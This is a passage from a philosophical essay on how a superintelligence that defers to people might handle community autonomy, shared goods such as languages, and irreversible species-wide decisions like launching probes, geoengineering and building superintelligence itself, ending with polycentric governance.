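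A superintelligence that defers to people's choices should not move a woman out of her community because it thinks she would be happier elsewhere. It could make sure that someone with no stake in her answer had told her privately about other ways to live and asked whether she wanted to stay, and then accept her answer. Her community might object that the question itself is an attack, and some people would find it unsettling. That is a strong reason not to keep asking an adult who has already answered, but a weaker reason not to ask a fifteen-year-old, who has never agreed to belong.

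### Standing by

Outsiders have usually had practical reasons to leave abuses inside a community alone. They didn't know about the abuses, misunderstood the customs, or would have needed soldiers to intervene. Marshall's worries about unfamiliar traditions and legal costs were also practical. A superintelligence might know Santa Clara's traditions better than any federal judge, hold a hearing at almost no cost, and stop a man from beating his child without hurting anyone. If it did nothing, its makers could no longer defend that by saying it was unable to help.

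Disagreement about what counts as abuse remains a reason for restraint. It has some force for arranged marriages and membership rules, but little for physical injuries such as a broken arm. A second reason is self-government. The members of Santa Clara voted to change their membership rule themselves, instead of having a court change it for them. A system that corrected every community overnight would deprive them all of the chance to make their own reforms. This reason is weakest when the people who suffer while waiting for reform have no vote.

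Superintelligence makes Kukathas's fear of a powerful centre more serious. Communities have sometimes evaded or outlasted states that tried to change them, but they could not outlast a superintelligence. If it stepped in wherever it judged something to be wrong, it would no longer be deferring to anyone. People would have to decide in advance which harms it should stop. A short list, such as killing, serious violence, sexual abuse and confinement, would give it less power than a general duty to prevent oppression. Before acting, it should normally tell an adult victim her options and let her choose, because she may want protection at home more than help leaving. For a small child, it would have to act first and bring in human judges afterwards.

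Even a short list could justify cameras in every bedroom. Many countries already handle a smaller version of this problem by requiring teachers and doctors to report child abuse they suspect in the course of their work, but not to search homes for it. A similar rule would let the system act on what it learned while teaching or treating a child. Any rule that leaves people some privacy will miss some abuse, and this one would miss some in families that avoided using the system.

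The system would often be involved in enforcing a community's decisions. If it runs the community's gates, vehicles and phones, the elders cannot keep a girl in without its cooperation. Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks it for a ride to an aunt who has left the community, and the elders tell it to keep the gate shut. If the system refuses to take sides and leaves the gate shut, the elders get what they want.

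## Goods that cannot be divided among individuals

The girl and the elders disagree about the gate because they live in the same place. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes ending such conflicts by giving each person a separate simulated world. A superintelligence would run each world to suit its owner and adjust it as their wishes changed. The owner could be a king, a slave or the only selfish person in a world of altruists, and could undo anything they regretted. Each person could then make nearly every decision alone.

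### A world for each person

Yampolskiy divides the task of aligning AI with humanity into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining them is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests. Giving each person a private world would make the combining step unnecessary, because Prude could live in a world where nobody ever wrote the indecent novel and Lewd could read it in his.

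The proposal assumes that someone has already found a way to learn people's values accurately. It also leaves the physical world to another superintelligence, which has to protect the computers and divide energy among the worlds. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such worlds. But if one person wants a much larger world than another, they still need a common rule for dividing the energy.

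He concludes that the arrangement is "strictly superior" for everyone except people who want others to be served worse. That exception covers fanatics who want heretics to suffer, but it is too narrow. Suppose the last 300 speakers of a language receive private worlds, and 290 of them choose to live in English. The other ten wish nobody any harm. Yet even if their worlds contain thousands of simulated speakers, they may have lost what they cared about most, which was talking to their neighbours in their language.

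Yampolskiy allows people to visit each other's worlds, or to share one and "divorce" later. He accepts that a shared world would suit each resident less well. The residents would also have to agree on its rules, so they would still face the problem of combining values, on a smaller scale.

### What a private copy can replace

Private simulated worlds could replace many public goods. The economist Paul Samuelson defined these in 1954 as goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave first combined this with the condition that suppliers can't exclude anyone. Clean air in a city meets both conditions, but each simulated world could have its own clean air. The security of the computers that run these worlds would remain a public good, because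 it protects every world.

Public goods are hard to fund voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. But each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station. Taxes can solve this problem because a taxpayer's money is just as useful for building the station whether or not they pay it willingly.

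One person can have a good of standing only if others lack it. A superintelligence that could build everyone a palace still could not make everyone the most admired singer in the country. In 1976, the economist Fred Hirsch included such goods in a larger group he called positional goods. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) defines Hirsch's term as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. They include Old Master paintings and beautiful landscapes as well as status symbols and leadership jobs.

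A private world could give the singer a simulated audience that adored her. Yampolskiy suggests making people forget that they are in a simulation, but then she would only believe that she had what she wanted. Nobody has a duty to provide her with real admirers, and no higher authority could put everyone in first place. The competitors may still want a common rule to limit the contest. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) illustrates Hirsch's argument with a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does. If applicants for the same few jobs spend ever more years studying, they could all save time by agreeing to stop sooner.

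Friendship requires other people's free participation. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, points out that what friends do together is part of the friendship itself, not merely a way of producing it. An AI companion designed to like its owner may be pleasant company, but it hasn't chosen to be his friend. If it could choose, it would be another person with claims of its own, so his world would no longer be private.

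### Taylor on language and culture

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that languages and cultures are "irreducibly social goods". Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, contrasts them with national defence, which protects many people at once but is valuable only for what it does for each of them. Taylor thought that the value of a language could not be broken down into benefits to individuals. People speak their own sentences, but those sentences have meaning only because of a system of words and rules that the speaker did not create. Similarly, someone can try to be a good mother or a good socialist only within a culture where people share some idea of what that involves. Taylor concluded that anyone who values speaking and acting must also value the language and culture that make them possible.

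Taylor argued that a language is more than a tool, because people need it in a stronger sense than they need tools. Nobody can imagine a Welsh pun without Welsh, whereas one can imagine some way for a neolithic village to build a pyramid despite having too few workers.

Chandran Kukathas, who would let communities govern themselves as long as members may leave, replied that only individuals gain or lose from such goods. He argued that a group has no interests beyond those of its members, and that nothing can be valuable unless it is valuable to someone. Keba doubts that this refutes Taylor. Taylor claimed that a language's value to each speaker makes no sense if one studies the speakers separately, not that the language benefits some being above them.

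Keba's own objection is that culture has conditions too. No culture could have beliefs about death if nobody died, so if Taylor values culture because it is a condition of action, he has no reason not to value the conditions of culture, including death. Being indispensable therefore isn't enough to earn something political protection, though culture may still be valuable. Needing a language also doesn't mean needing a particular one. If Welsh disappeared, the grandchildren of its speakers could joke, argue and pray in English, so the case for keeping Welsh has to appeal to what people value in Welsh.

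Who should decide depends little on whether Taylor or Kukathas is right. Even if only individuals can benefit or suffer from what happens to a language, they gain or lose it together, and no one can take a private share of it.

### Whether anyone has a right to such a good

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that no individual could have a right to the survival of a dying language, even though its remaining speakers may feel that somebody owes them this. On his view, a person has a right to something when her interest in it, considered on its own, is important enough to impose duties on others. But a communal good has value only to the members of a group considered together.

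Marmor (2001) argues in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* that people can benefit individually from things they can't enjoy alone. A lively party, for example, is good for the guests, "not for the party". But he sees a moral obstacle to claiming such goods as a right. A right to a flourishing culture would oblige other people to share its values, and he thinks adults should be free to choose their own.

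Denise Réaume argued that rights to goods such as a shared language can belong only to groups. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, she had in mind rights against outsiders. A linguistic minority might have a right to arrangements that let it keep using its language, but not a right to force reluctant members to speak it. Morauta thinks individuals could have some rights of this kind, depending on how strong their interest is and how heavy a duty the right would impose. But he doubts that one person's interest in speaking her native language could oblige others to speak it with her.

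They therefore disagree more about who can hold the right than about what its holder can demand. Marmor's list of legitimate claims is the most useful for a superintelligence that defers to people. Members may claim a fair share of their community's cultural resources, and a minority may claim the material conditions its culture needs. He would also let a community subsidise activities for members who follow its dress code, but not impose the code by direct pressure. The distinction between subsidy and pressure weakens if the community controls its members' only access to an AI tutor, because few parents could realistically refuse the subsidy.

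### A tutor, a newspaper and a companion for everyone

People could lose shared goods even without entering a simulation. Suppose each child in a village has a superb AI tutor, and one child learns about the local strike, another about a flood and a third about the railway. Each may know more history than children once did in a shared class, but they will have less to argue about together. Their parents may have the same difficulty at a council meeting if each reads a personalized newspaper.

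Most research so far concerns the opposite worry, that AI makes people too similar. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises several experiments. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but also more alike. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Such studies usually cover a single session or a limited sample, so they provide little evidence about how a culture changes over years.

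*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the stronger claim that different AI models converge on the same few ideas. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form just two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 9,000 answers from 15 newer models on time and eleven other topics. Of the 750 answers about time, 80.5% mentioned a river. Only 13.6% mentioned a weaver, which was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics.

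The original study counted answers as alike if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas in answer to the same prompt also passed that threshold. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so these false matches don't account for all the sameness. But neither study compared the models with people, who might also give similar answers. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, which suggests that users can counter some of the sameness.

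People may also start to express themselves in similar ways while still thinking differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined programs that people submitted to Kaggle's data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Contestants' coding style became more uniform, but their approaches to the problems did not.

Personalised AI could reverse the drift towards one style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares shared and personal models. In its equations, a writer's style settles at a weighted average of her preferred style and her AI's. Suppose one writer prefers to use a dialect word in 60% of the places where it fits and another in 20%, while the AI they share uses it in 40%. If both writers give the AI nine times as much weight as their own taste, they end up at 42% and 38%. Retraining the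 AI on what they write can move both figures, but the gap between them stays at 4 points.

If each writer instead has an AI that learns only from her, then under the same assumptions the writers eventually return to 60% and 20%. If a fifth of what each AI learns comes from the average of everyone's writing, the gap settles at about 14 points. These calculations concern style and don't show whether people with personal AI would still know the same facts or stories.

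The size of the group an AI learns from may matter. An AI shared by the whole world would wear away the differences between villages, while a separate AI for each person could wear away what villagers have in common. One that learned from a community might preserve both. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers this possibility for Hakka, a Chinese minority language. AI rewriting can remove dialect words and kinship terms while keeping the factual meaning, but AI could also help people produce more in Hakka without narrowing the language much.

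Some uniformity is useful even across communities. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) observes that a standard AI summary of a topic such as inflation narrows the range of viewpoints people see but gives millions of them a shared factual baseline. People who have to make a decision together need a common source that any of them can check, though they don't all need to read the same newspaper.

AI companions could damage shared goods in another way, by giving people a reason to stay at home. Thejaswi and colleagues show that writers may conform too much because they ignore how much others benefit from their distinctiveness. People may likewise withdraw too much because they ignore how much others benefit from their company. Suppose a choir has 15 members and needs at least 12 to keep going. Five members would enjoy singing with a simulated choir more, by 1 unit each, and the other ten would enjoy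 it less, by 7 units each. If the five leave, the choir closes. They gain 5 units in total, while the other ten, left with the simulated choir, lose 70.

The choir has no right to keep them, but it needs only two of the five to stay, and each would give up just 1 unit. A superintelligence could point this out before anyone left, and the other ten could offer the two something in return, such as the solos. This would work less well for friendship, since a friend who comes only for a reward isn't offering what the other person wanted.

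### Matching the decision to the participants

The group that decides about a shared good should include the people who take part in it. For a friendship, that means two people. For the Hakka language, it means speakers scattered across several countries rather than the residents of any one village or state. They could vote on which spelling their schoolbooks use and which words their AI tutors teach. A single village of speakers shouldn't decide this for all the others, and neither should the billions of people who don't speak Hakka. It is harder to decide exactly who belongs in the group, because learners and speakers' children also have a stake, and the speakers should not be able to exclude them from the vote.

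The speakers of a language may choose a standard spelling together, but they may not force individuals to use it or to speak the language at all. A poet may ignore the standard, and a woman who prefers English at home may speak English. Taxes for schools and broadcasts in Hakka are easier to justify than such compulsion, because they pay for conditions the language needs without making anyone value it. Communities may compel children to some extent. Marmor notes that cultures survive partly because schools teach them to reluctant pupils. A community may do this as long as its children also learn that other ways of life exist.

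A few shared goods may belong to all of humanity. There is only one original Earth, so its supply is fixed, like that of Old Master paintings. Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters little if people have a good substitute, and many might be satisfied with a simulated copy of every beach and forest. But if someone cares about the planet where her ancestors lived, a copy would not be that planet, even if she couldn't tell the difference.

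The people of a valley can still decide where to put a barn without a world vote, because the Earth remains after they build it. But if a group took the planet apart to make computers for private worlds, everyone who cared about the Earth would lose it, including people who had never visited the valley.

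## Irreversible decisions that bind the whole species

A decision is a reserved matter, which no group smaller than humanity as a whole may decide alone, if it is irreversible, imposes a loss on everyone, and leaves no one able to opt out. Dismantling the Earth would meet all three conditions. If a decision fails to meet even one of them, it can usually be left to a lower level, perhaps with a duty to compensate outsiders for ordinary spillovers.

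### Three marks and why each is needed

No decision should belong to all of humanity just because it is irreversible, affects many people or leaves them unable to opt out. Every death is irreversible, so a test of irreversibility alone would let the world vote on whether a patient may refuse a heart operation. When the US Federal Reserve raises its interest rate, it affects borrowers in almost every country, but it can lower the rate again at its next meeting. People often can't opt out of quite small things, such as the noise of a neighbour's building work.

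Even two marks together may not be enough.

| Decision | Cannot be undone | Reaches everyone | Those affected cannot opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician publishes a proof | Yes | Yes | No |
| A region floods a valley for a reservoir | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company launches satellites that brighten the night sky | No | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory destroys the last samples of smallpox virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
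| A group launches self-replicating probes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Publishing a proof is irreversible, but people are free to ignore it. Publishing instructions for making a contagious virus is different because nobody can ignore an epidemic. A decision about a single valley belongs to the region and the people who live there. Satellites that affect the sky call for a global rule, but the world can try one, observe the effect on the sky and bring the satellites down if necessary.

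Governments already treat the smallpox samples much like a reserved matter. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the known stocks, and the World Health Assembly, where each member state has a vote, has repeatedly put off destroying them so that research can continue. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by post. Destroying the smallpox samples would therefore be less final than it once would have been. A superintelligence could make many more losses reversible, for example by recreating extinct species from their genetic records, but it could also make new irreversible acts possible.

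Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that very capable AI could preserve a set of values, and pursue them competently, for millions of years or more. They call a feature of society locked in once its long-term future becomes much less uncertain. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts their definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but admits that this definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary lasting influence.

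MacAskill also describes how a temporary step can become permanent. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. So people need to know whether they could undo the next step today, and also whether those who take it will gain the power to stop anyone from undoing it later.

### What a choice is worth while it stays open

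*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a precise economic reason for caution about irreversible acts. It considers whether to develop a piece of wild land, given that developers can still build on it later but can't restore the wilderness once they have built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching probes today gives humanity an even chance of gaining 100 units of well-being or losing 80. The average is a gain of 10, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors launching. Now suppose that researchers will know in ten years which outcome to expect. If humanity waits and launches only if they expect the gain, it has an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing, an average of 50. If the delay loses 15 units, waiting is still worth 35. The ordinary analysis goes wrong because it compares launching now only with never launching.

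The benefit of waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the example uses plain averages. The OECD calls this benefit quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If humanity could easily recall the probes after bad news, it could launch them at once and lose little.

A superintelligence would change the third condition. If it could settle the physical questions about probes in a month, we would lose almost nothing by waiting that month and would have no excuse for launching sooner. But those questions would then give us little reason to wait longer. The remaining questions would be about what people want for the galaxy, and people may need decades of argument to answer them, however quickly a superintelligence can advise them.

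Option value is a reason to wait before making an irreversible decision, but a single group could wait on its own, so option value by itself doesn't explain why the group should have to ask anyone else.

### Twenty groups with good intentions

Suppose that twenty groups can each launch probes, that a launch would be a disaster, and that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one group launches is about 64%. With a hundred groups, it would be over 99%.

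Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They assume that every group cares only about the common good, so the problem arises from error, not malice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to an auction, where the winner has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the group that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. An EA Forum article on the curse mentions rabbits, which a single landowner introduced to Australia.

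Bostrom and his colleagues propose a principle of conformity that discourages anyone from acting alone. One way to follow it is to vote. If the twenty groups launched only when a majority judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall below one in a billion.

This works only if the groups make mistakes independently. If all twenty ask the same superintelligence, and it has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistaken launch without a vote falls from 64% to 5%. With a majority vote the chance is also 5%, much higher than if the groups made mistakes independently, because all twenty vote the wrong way whenever the system is wrong. Before a vote on a reserved matter, humanity would therefore need advice from systems built in different ways, and people who had formed a view before they asked for advice.

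Better advice also wouldn't stop a group that understood the danger and wanted to launch anyway. With twenty groups, there is a fair chance that one has values unusual enough to want that.

A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. Dissidents and whistleblowers do a great deal of good, and a general duty to conform would silence them. That is a sound reason not to impose such a duty in most of life. The argument is weaker for decisions reserved for all of humanity, because a mistaken whistleblower doesn't usually bind the whole species permanently.

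The curse is also a reason not to require unanimity. If any of the twenty groups could veto a safe and valuable project, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly fearing it, there would again be a 64% chance that at least one of them blocked it. Requiring a supermajority is better than letting any group proceed alone or giving every group a veto.

### Genes, sunlight and signals

Most heritable gene editing doesn't need a decision by all of humanity, because it wouldn't affect the whole species. An edit to one copy of a gene passes to about half of a carrier's children. If carriers have two children each, the next generation will have about as many carriers as this one, so an edit that gives no reproductive advantage won't spread. The edited child can't opt out, and some descendants will live in other regions. These are good reasons for national or international safety standards, but not for giving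 everyone on Earth a vote on whether one couple may remove the gene for Huntington's disease.

Some genetic edits would have all three marks. Engineers could design a gene that nearly all of a carrier's descendants inherit, or parents everywhere could choose children who would never question the morals of their parents' time. MacAskill worries about the second case because if people can choose the next generation's values, new generations may stop correcting old ones.

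The law doesn't draw this distinction. UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and says that interventions in the germ line, the cells that pass genes to descendants, could be contrary to human dignity. The word "symbolic" is useful because if the genome were literally common property, the world might claim a say in who has children. But the declaration isn't legally binding. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos, a Chinese court jailed him under Chinese law. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, forbids heritable edits, but only in countries that have ratified it, and Britain and Germany never signed.

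Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. A single country could probably afford it. At first it is reversible, because the particles fall out within a year or two. But if spraying had masked several decades of warming, a sudden stop would bring that warming back much faster than it would otherwise have come. A short trial is therefore a spillover problem, but a programme becomes a reserved matter once the world can no longer safely stop it. The worldwide decision should be made before the programme grows that large.

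Existing law does little to restrict climate engineering. A 1976 convention bans changing the environment as a weapon, but it doesn't apply to a country that alters the climate intending to help. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on climate engineering apart from small-scale research, but the request isn't binding and the United States isn't a party to the convention.

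Messages to extraterrestrials are the least understood case. In 2017 a group beamed a message towards a star about twelve light years away, and no treaty required it to consult anyone. Researchers who listen for alien signals have a voluntary rule against replying to one without international consultation, but the rule doesn't cover sending the first message. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message that would give a future AI a reason to treat humanity well, in case other civilisations were watching. The idea is public-spirited, and it is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, since anyone with a large enough transmitter could make the decision for everyone.

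Most senders will reach nobody, and no superintelligence can estimate how aliens behave without evidence about them. A possibility of harm can't be enough to reserve a decision for all of humanity, or every decision would qualify. The deciding reason to reserve this one is that delay does little harm. The stars will still be there in a century, and few people's lives get worse if the message goes later.

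### Who may claim the stars

International lawyers call things that belong to everyone the "common heritage of mankind". One example is the deep seabed, which no state may own under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. An international authority licenses mining there and must share the benefits. Such protection depends on the strongest states being willing to respect it. The United States never ratified the convention, and in 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up permits for companies to mine the seabed under American law.

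The law of space is weaker still. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, requires them to supervise their own companies, and calls the exploration of space "the province of all mankind". *Star Wars* (2025), from the British think tank Common Wealth, argues that this makes space a commons, which companies are now eroding. Others reply that the treaty gives every state a right to use space without making space common property. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have settled the question by declaring the Moon a common heritage, but the major space powers did not join. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025) notes that no global body has clear authority over space resources, while the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have their own licensing systems. Any state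 can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), two astronomers, argue that the Cold War-era institutions for governing space no longer work. Control over launches is also becoming concentrated. A Forethought podcast in November 2026 discussed why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares firms like SpaceX with the East India Companies, which exploited unclear law and blurred the line between public and private authority.

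Claims on other stars may be a matter reserved for humanity as a whole, unlike mining one asteroid, since there are many others. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If a settled star is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. Auctioning the claims would favour whoever was richest at the time.

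In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this fear repeats Marx's mistake. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates the world market today. Trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, whoever owned them first. They therefore prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if assigned on a "seizers keepers" basis, to common ownership, which gives nobody much reason to put a resource to use.

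Goldstein and Salib are right that the first owners of a resource needn't be its last users. But sellers are paid for what they give up, so trade can leave the first owners' share of wealth largely intact. Goldstein and Salib also mention that a government broke up Standard Oil, but a government on Earth could not do that to the owner of a distant galaxy, who would hear of the order millions of years later.

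In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes measures more modest than common ownership. He would delay large-scale space settlement and add a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone could travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Limits could also take effect automatically, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that enough countries probably wouldn't agree to a serious delay, and that it is more promising to settle early how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

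Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) goes further and proposes rules for the settlers themselves. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligence strong enough to overrule the colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or, if physics allows it, destroying the universe. It would also stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The colony would govern itself on everything else. This is close to a form of subsidiarity that reserves very few decisions for a higher authority.

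Forethought sets out serious drawbacks to the proposal. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fault, but using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was defective. The nightwatchmen might also have to watch every large factory. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that they would enforce only the narrow code. Humanity could vote to amend the code, but the amendment would spread no faster than light, so in practice most of the code would have to be right before the first launch. Writing the code would therefore be a reserved matter, just as launching would be.

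### The long reflection and deals that can't wait

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before making any irreversible choices. MacAskill thought it could be worth spending many centuries on this.

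Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection because free societies grow, and growth brings change whether or not anyone has finished reflecting. An economy growing 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, and stopping that growth would take very intrusive government. If the long reflection only means that people keep arguing while life goes on, they add, free societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligence might do the reflecting in an hour, but someone would then have to choose between forcing its conclusions on people and letting it try to persuade them like anybody else.

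The objection works against a general pause but not against a short list of forbidden acts. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 700 years to grow a billionfold. A ban on leaving the solar system would hardly restrict that economy before then. With superintelligence the economy might double every six months, and the same growth would take only 15 years. The reflection would then have to be much shorter than its proponents imagined, or growth would have to slow.

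Waiting preserves some options, but it also makes some agreements impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares these agreements with insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. As long as the United States and China don't know which of them will lead in AI, each might prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on having all of it or none. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share.

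*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), the author's summary, accepts that people could sign away enormous things before they were wise enough to do so, and suggests limiting how much anyone may stake and allowing plainly misconceived deals to be cancelled. It also describes voluntary agreements as hurting nobody else. That is doubtful if two governments divide the stars between them, because most of humanity belongs to neither country. In a comment on the summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to apply them later, which would keep more options open.

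MacAskill's idea of explicitly temporary commitments is useful because a rule that lapses unless people renew it isn't irreversible, so fewer people need to agree before trying it. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Talks on permanent ones started five years later, and the interim status helped bring in countries other than the United States. But an expiry date only helps if the people in charge can't use the intervening years to make renewal certain.

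### Whether to build superintelligence at all

The decision to build a superintelligence has all three marks. If its makers lost control of it, people might never regain control. MacAskill thinks that if they kept control, the company or country in charge could become something like a world government. Either way, the result would affect people who never used the system and could not avoid it. Several companies are also trying to build one, each relying on its own judgement of the risk, as in the example of the twenty groups.

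In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence that treats the decision to develop superintelligence as one reserved for humanity as a whole. It calls for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement had over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

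The condition of public support matters most here because scientists who establish that a system is safe are still, in Estlund's terms, experts and not bosses. The Statement doesn't specify whose support would count or how much would be enough. A comment on a post about it, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), quotes a poll of Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. In that poll, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

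On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he fears a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public can trust that AI serves good ends. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

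Burnham's plan would put conditions on how companies build AI but leave open whether they should build superintelligence. It would be an agreement among the governments of large economies, so most countries would not be represented directly. It could still do a lot of good, because those governments have authority over most of the companies involved, and independent checks would produce some of the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile. But it would not amount to humanity's consent, and a superintelligence that defers to people could not help obtain that consent beforehand, because it would have to be built before it could organise a worldwide vote.

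### When waiting does harm

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. The strongest form of this objection is that delay is also a choice, with irreversible effects for some people. About 60 million people die each year, and if a superintelligence could cure most diseases, many of those who died during a delay would have lived.

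This is true, and the calculation of option value already includes it. In the example of the probes, waiting was worth 50 minus the losses from delay, and launching at once was worth 10, so waiting is better only while those losses are below 40. Anyone who wants humanity to wait should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when, and an open-ended ban with no research behind it would fail that test. Still, a delay that causes many deaths leaves survivors who can choose differently next year, while a disaster that kills everyone or puts someone in permanent control removes that choice.

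When humanity can't agree, Yudkowsky's instruction to leave options open is a better default than inaction. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth and the world assembly were deadlocked, doing nothing would leave humanity with no further choices, so leaving options open would mean deflecting the asteroid.

### A lever for the majority

A reserved list could also become an excuse for controlling everything. A majority might claim a vote on who has children, arguing that each birth is irreversible, affects the climate and has effects nobody can opt out of. Police who search factories for probe engines could also search for banned books. MacAskill himself warns that a minimal set of shared moral rules could grow into a much more thorough one.

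Several limits would make this harder. The list should name particular acts, such as launching self-replicating probes beyond the solar system, because a heading such as "threats to the future of humanity" could cover almost anything. An act should qualify only on its own effects, without adding up everyone's similar acts as the US Supreme Court did with Filburn's wheat in Wickard v. Filburn. A launch would qualify because a single one could lead to the settlement of the galaxy, but a birth would not, because its effect on the climate is imperceptible. A price on emissions can deal with the combined effect of many births, or of many people eating beef. Humanity should also decide only the question before it. It may refuse a group permission to launch, but it may not make permission conditional on changes to the syllabus in the group's schools.

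Someone must still enforce these limits and have the authority to decide what is on the list. Even with the limits in place, it isn't safe to let 51% of humanity take an irreversible step, because people not yet born will live with the result but have no vote, and the losing 49% can't reopen the question after the next election. Acting on a reserved matter should therefore require much broader agreement than continuing to wait, and even a nearly unanimous decision shouldn't take away individuals' protected choices.

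## Nested institutions as a design for many levels

If humanity as a whole decides only a few reserved matters, states, regions, villages and individuals will decide everything else, and their decisions will often conflict. One solution is a hierarchy in which each body obeys the one above it. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied an alternative called polycentric governance, in which many partly independent decision-making bodies overlap under shared rules.

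### Los Angeles without Gargantua

In the mid-twentieth century, American reformers complained that large cities had too many governments. Towns, counties and special districts overlapped within a single urban area, and the reformers wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, called the merged government Gargantua. They agreed that it could run a harbour or an airport well, but expected it to handle small matters clumsily. Residents might wait two or three years for a new pavement even if they were paying for it themselves.

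They argued that the right size of government depends on the problem. Pasadena had severe smog but was too small to control the air over southern California, so counties and then the state took over. A playground matters mainly to its neighbourhood, so a city of three million may be the wrong body to plan one.

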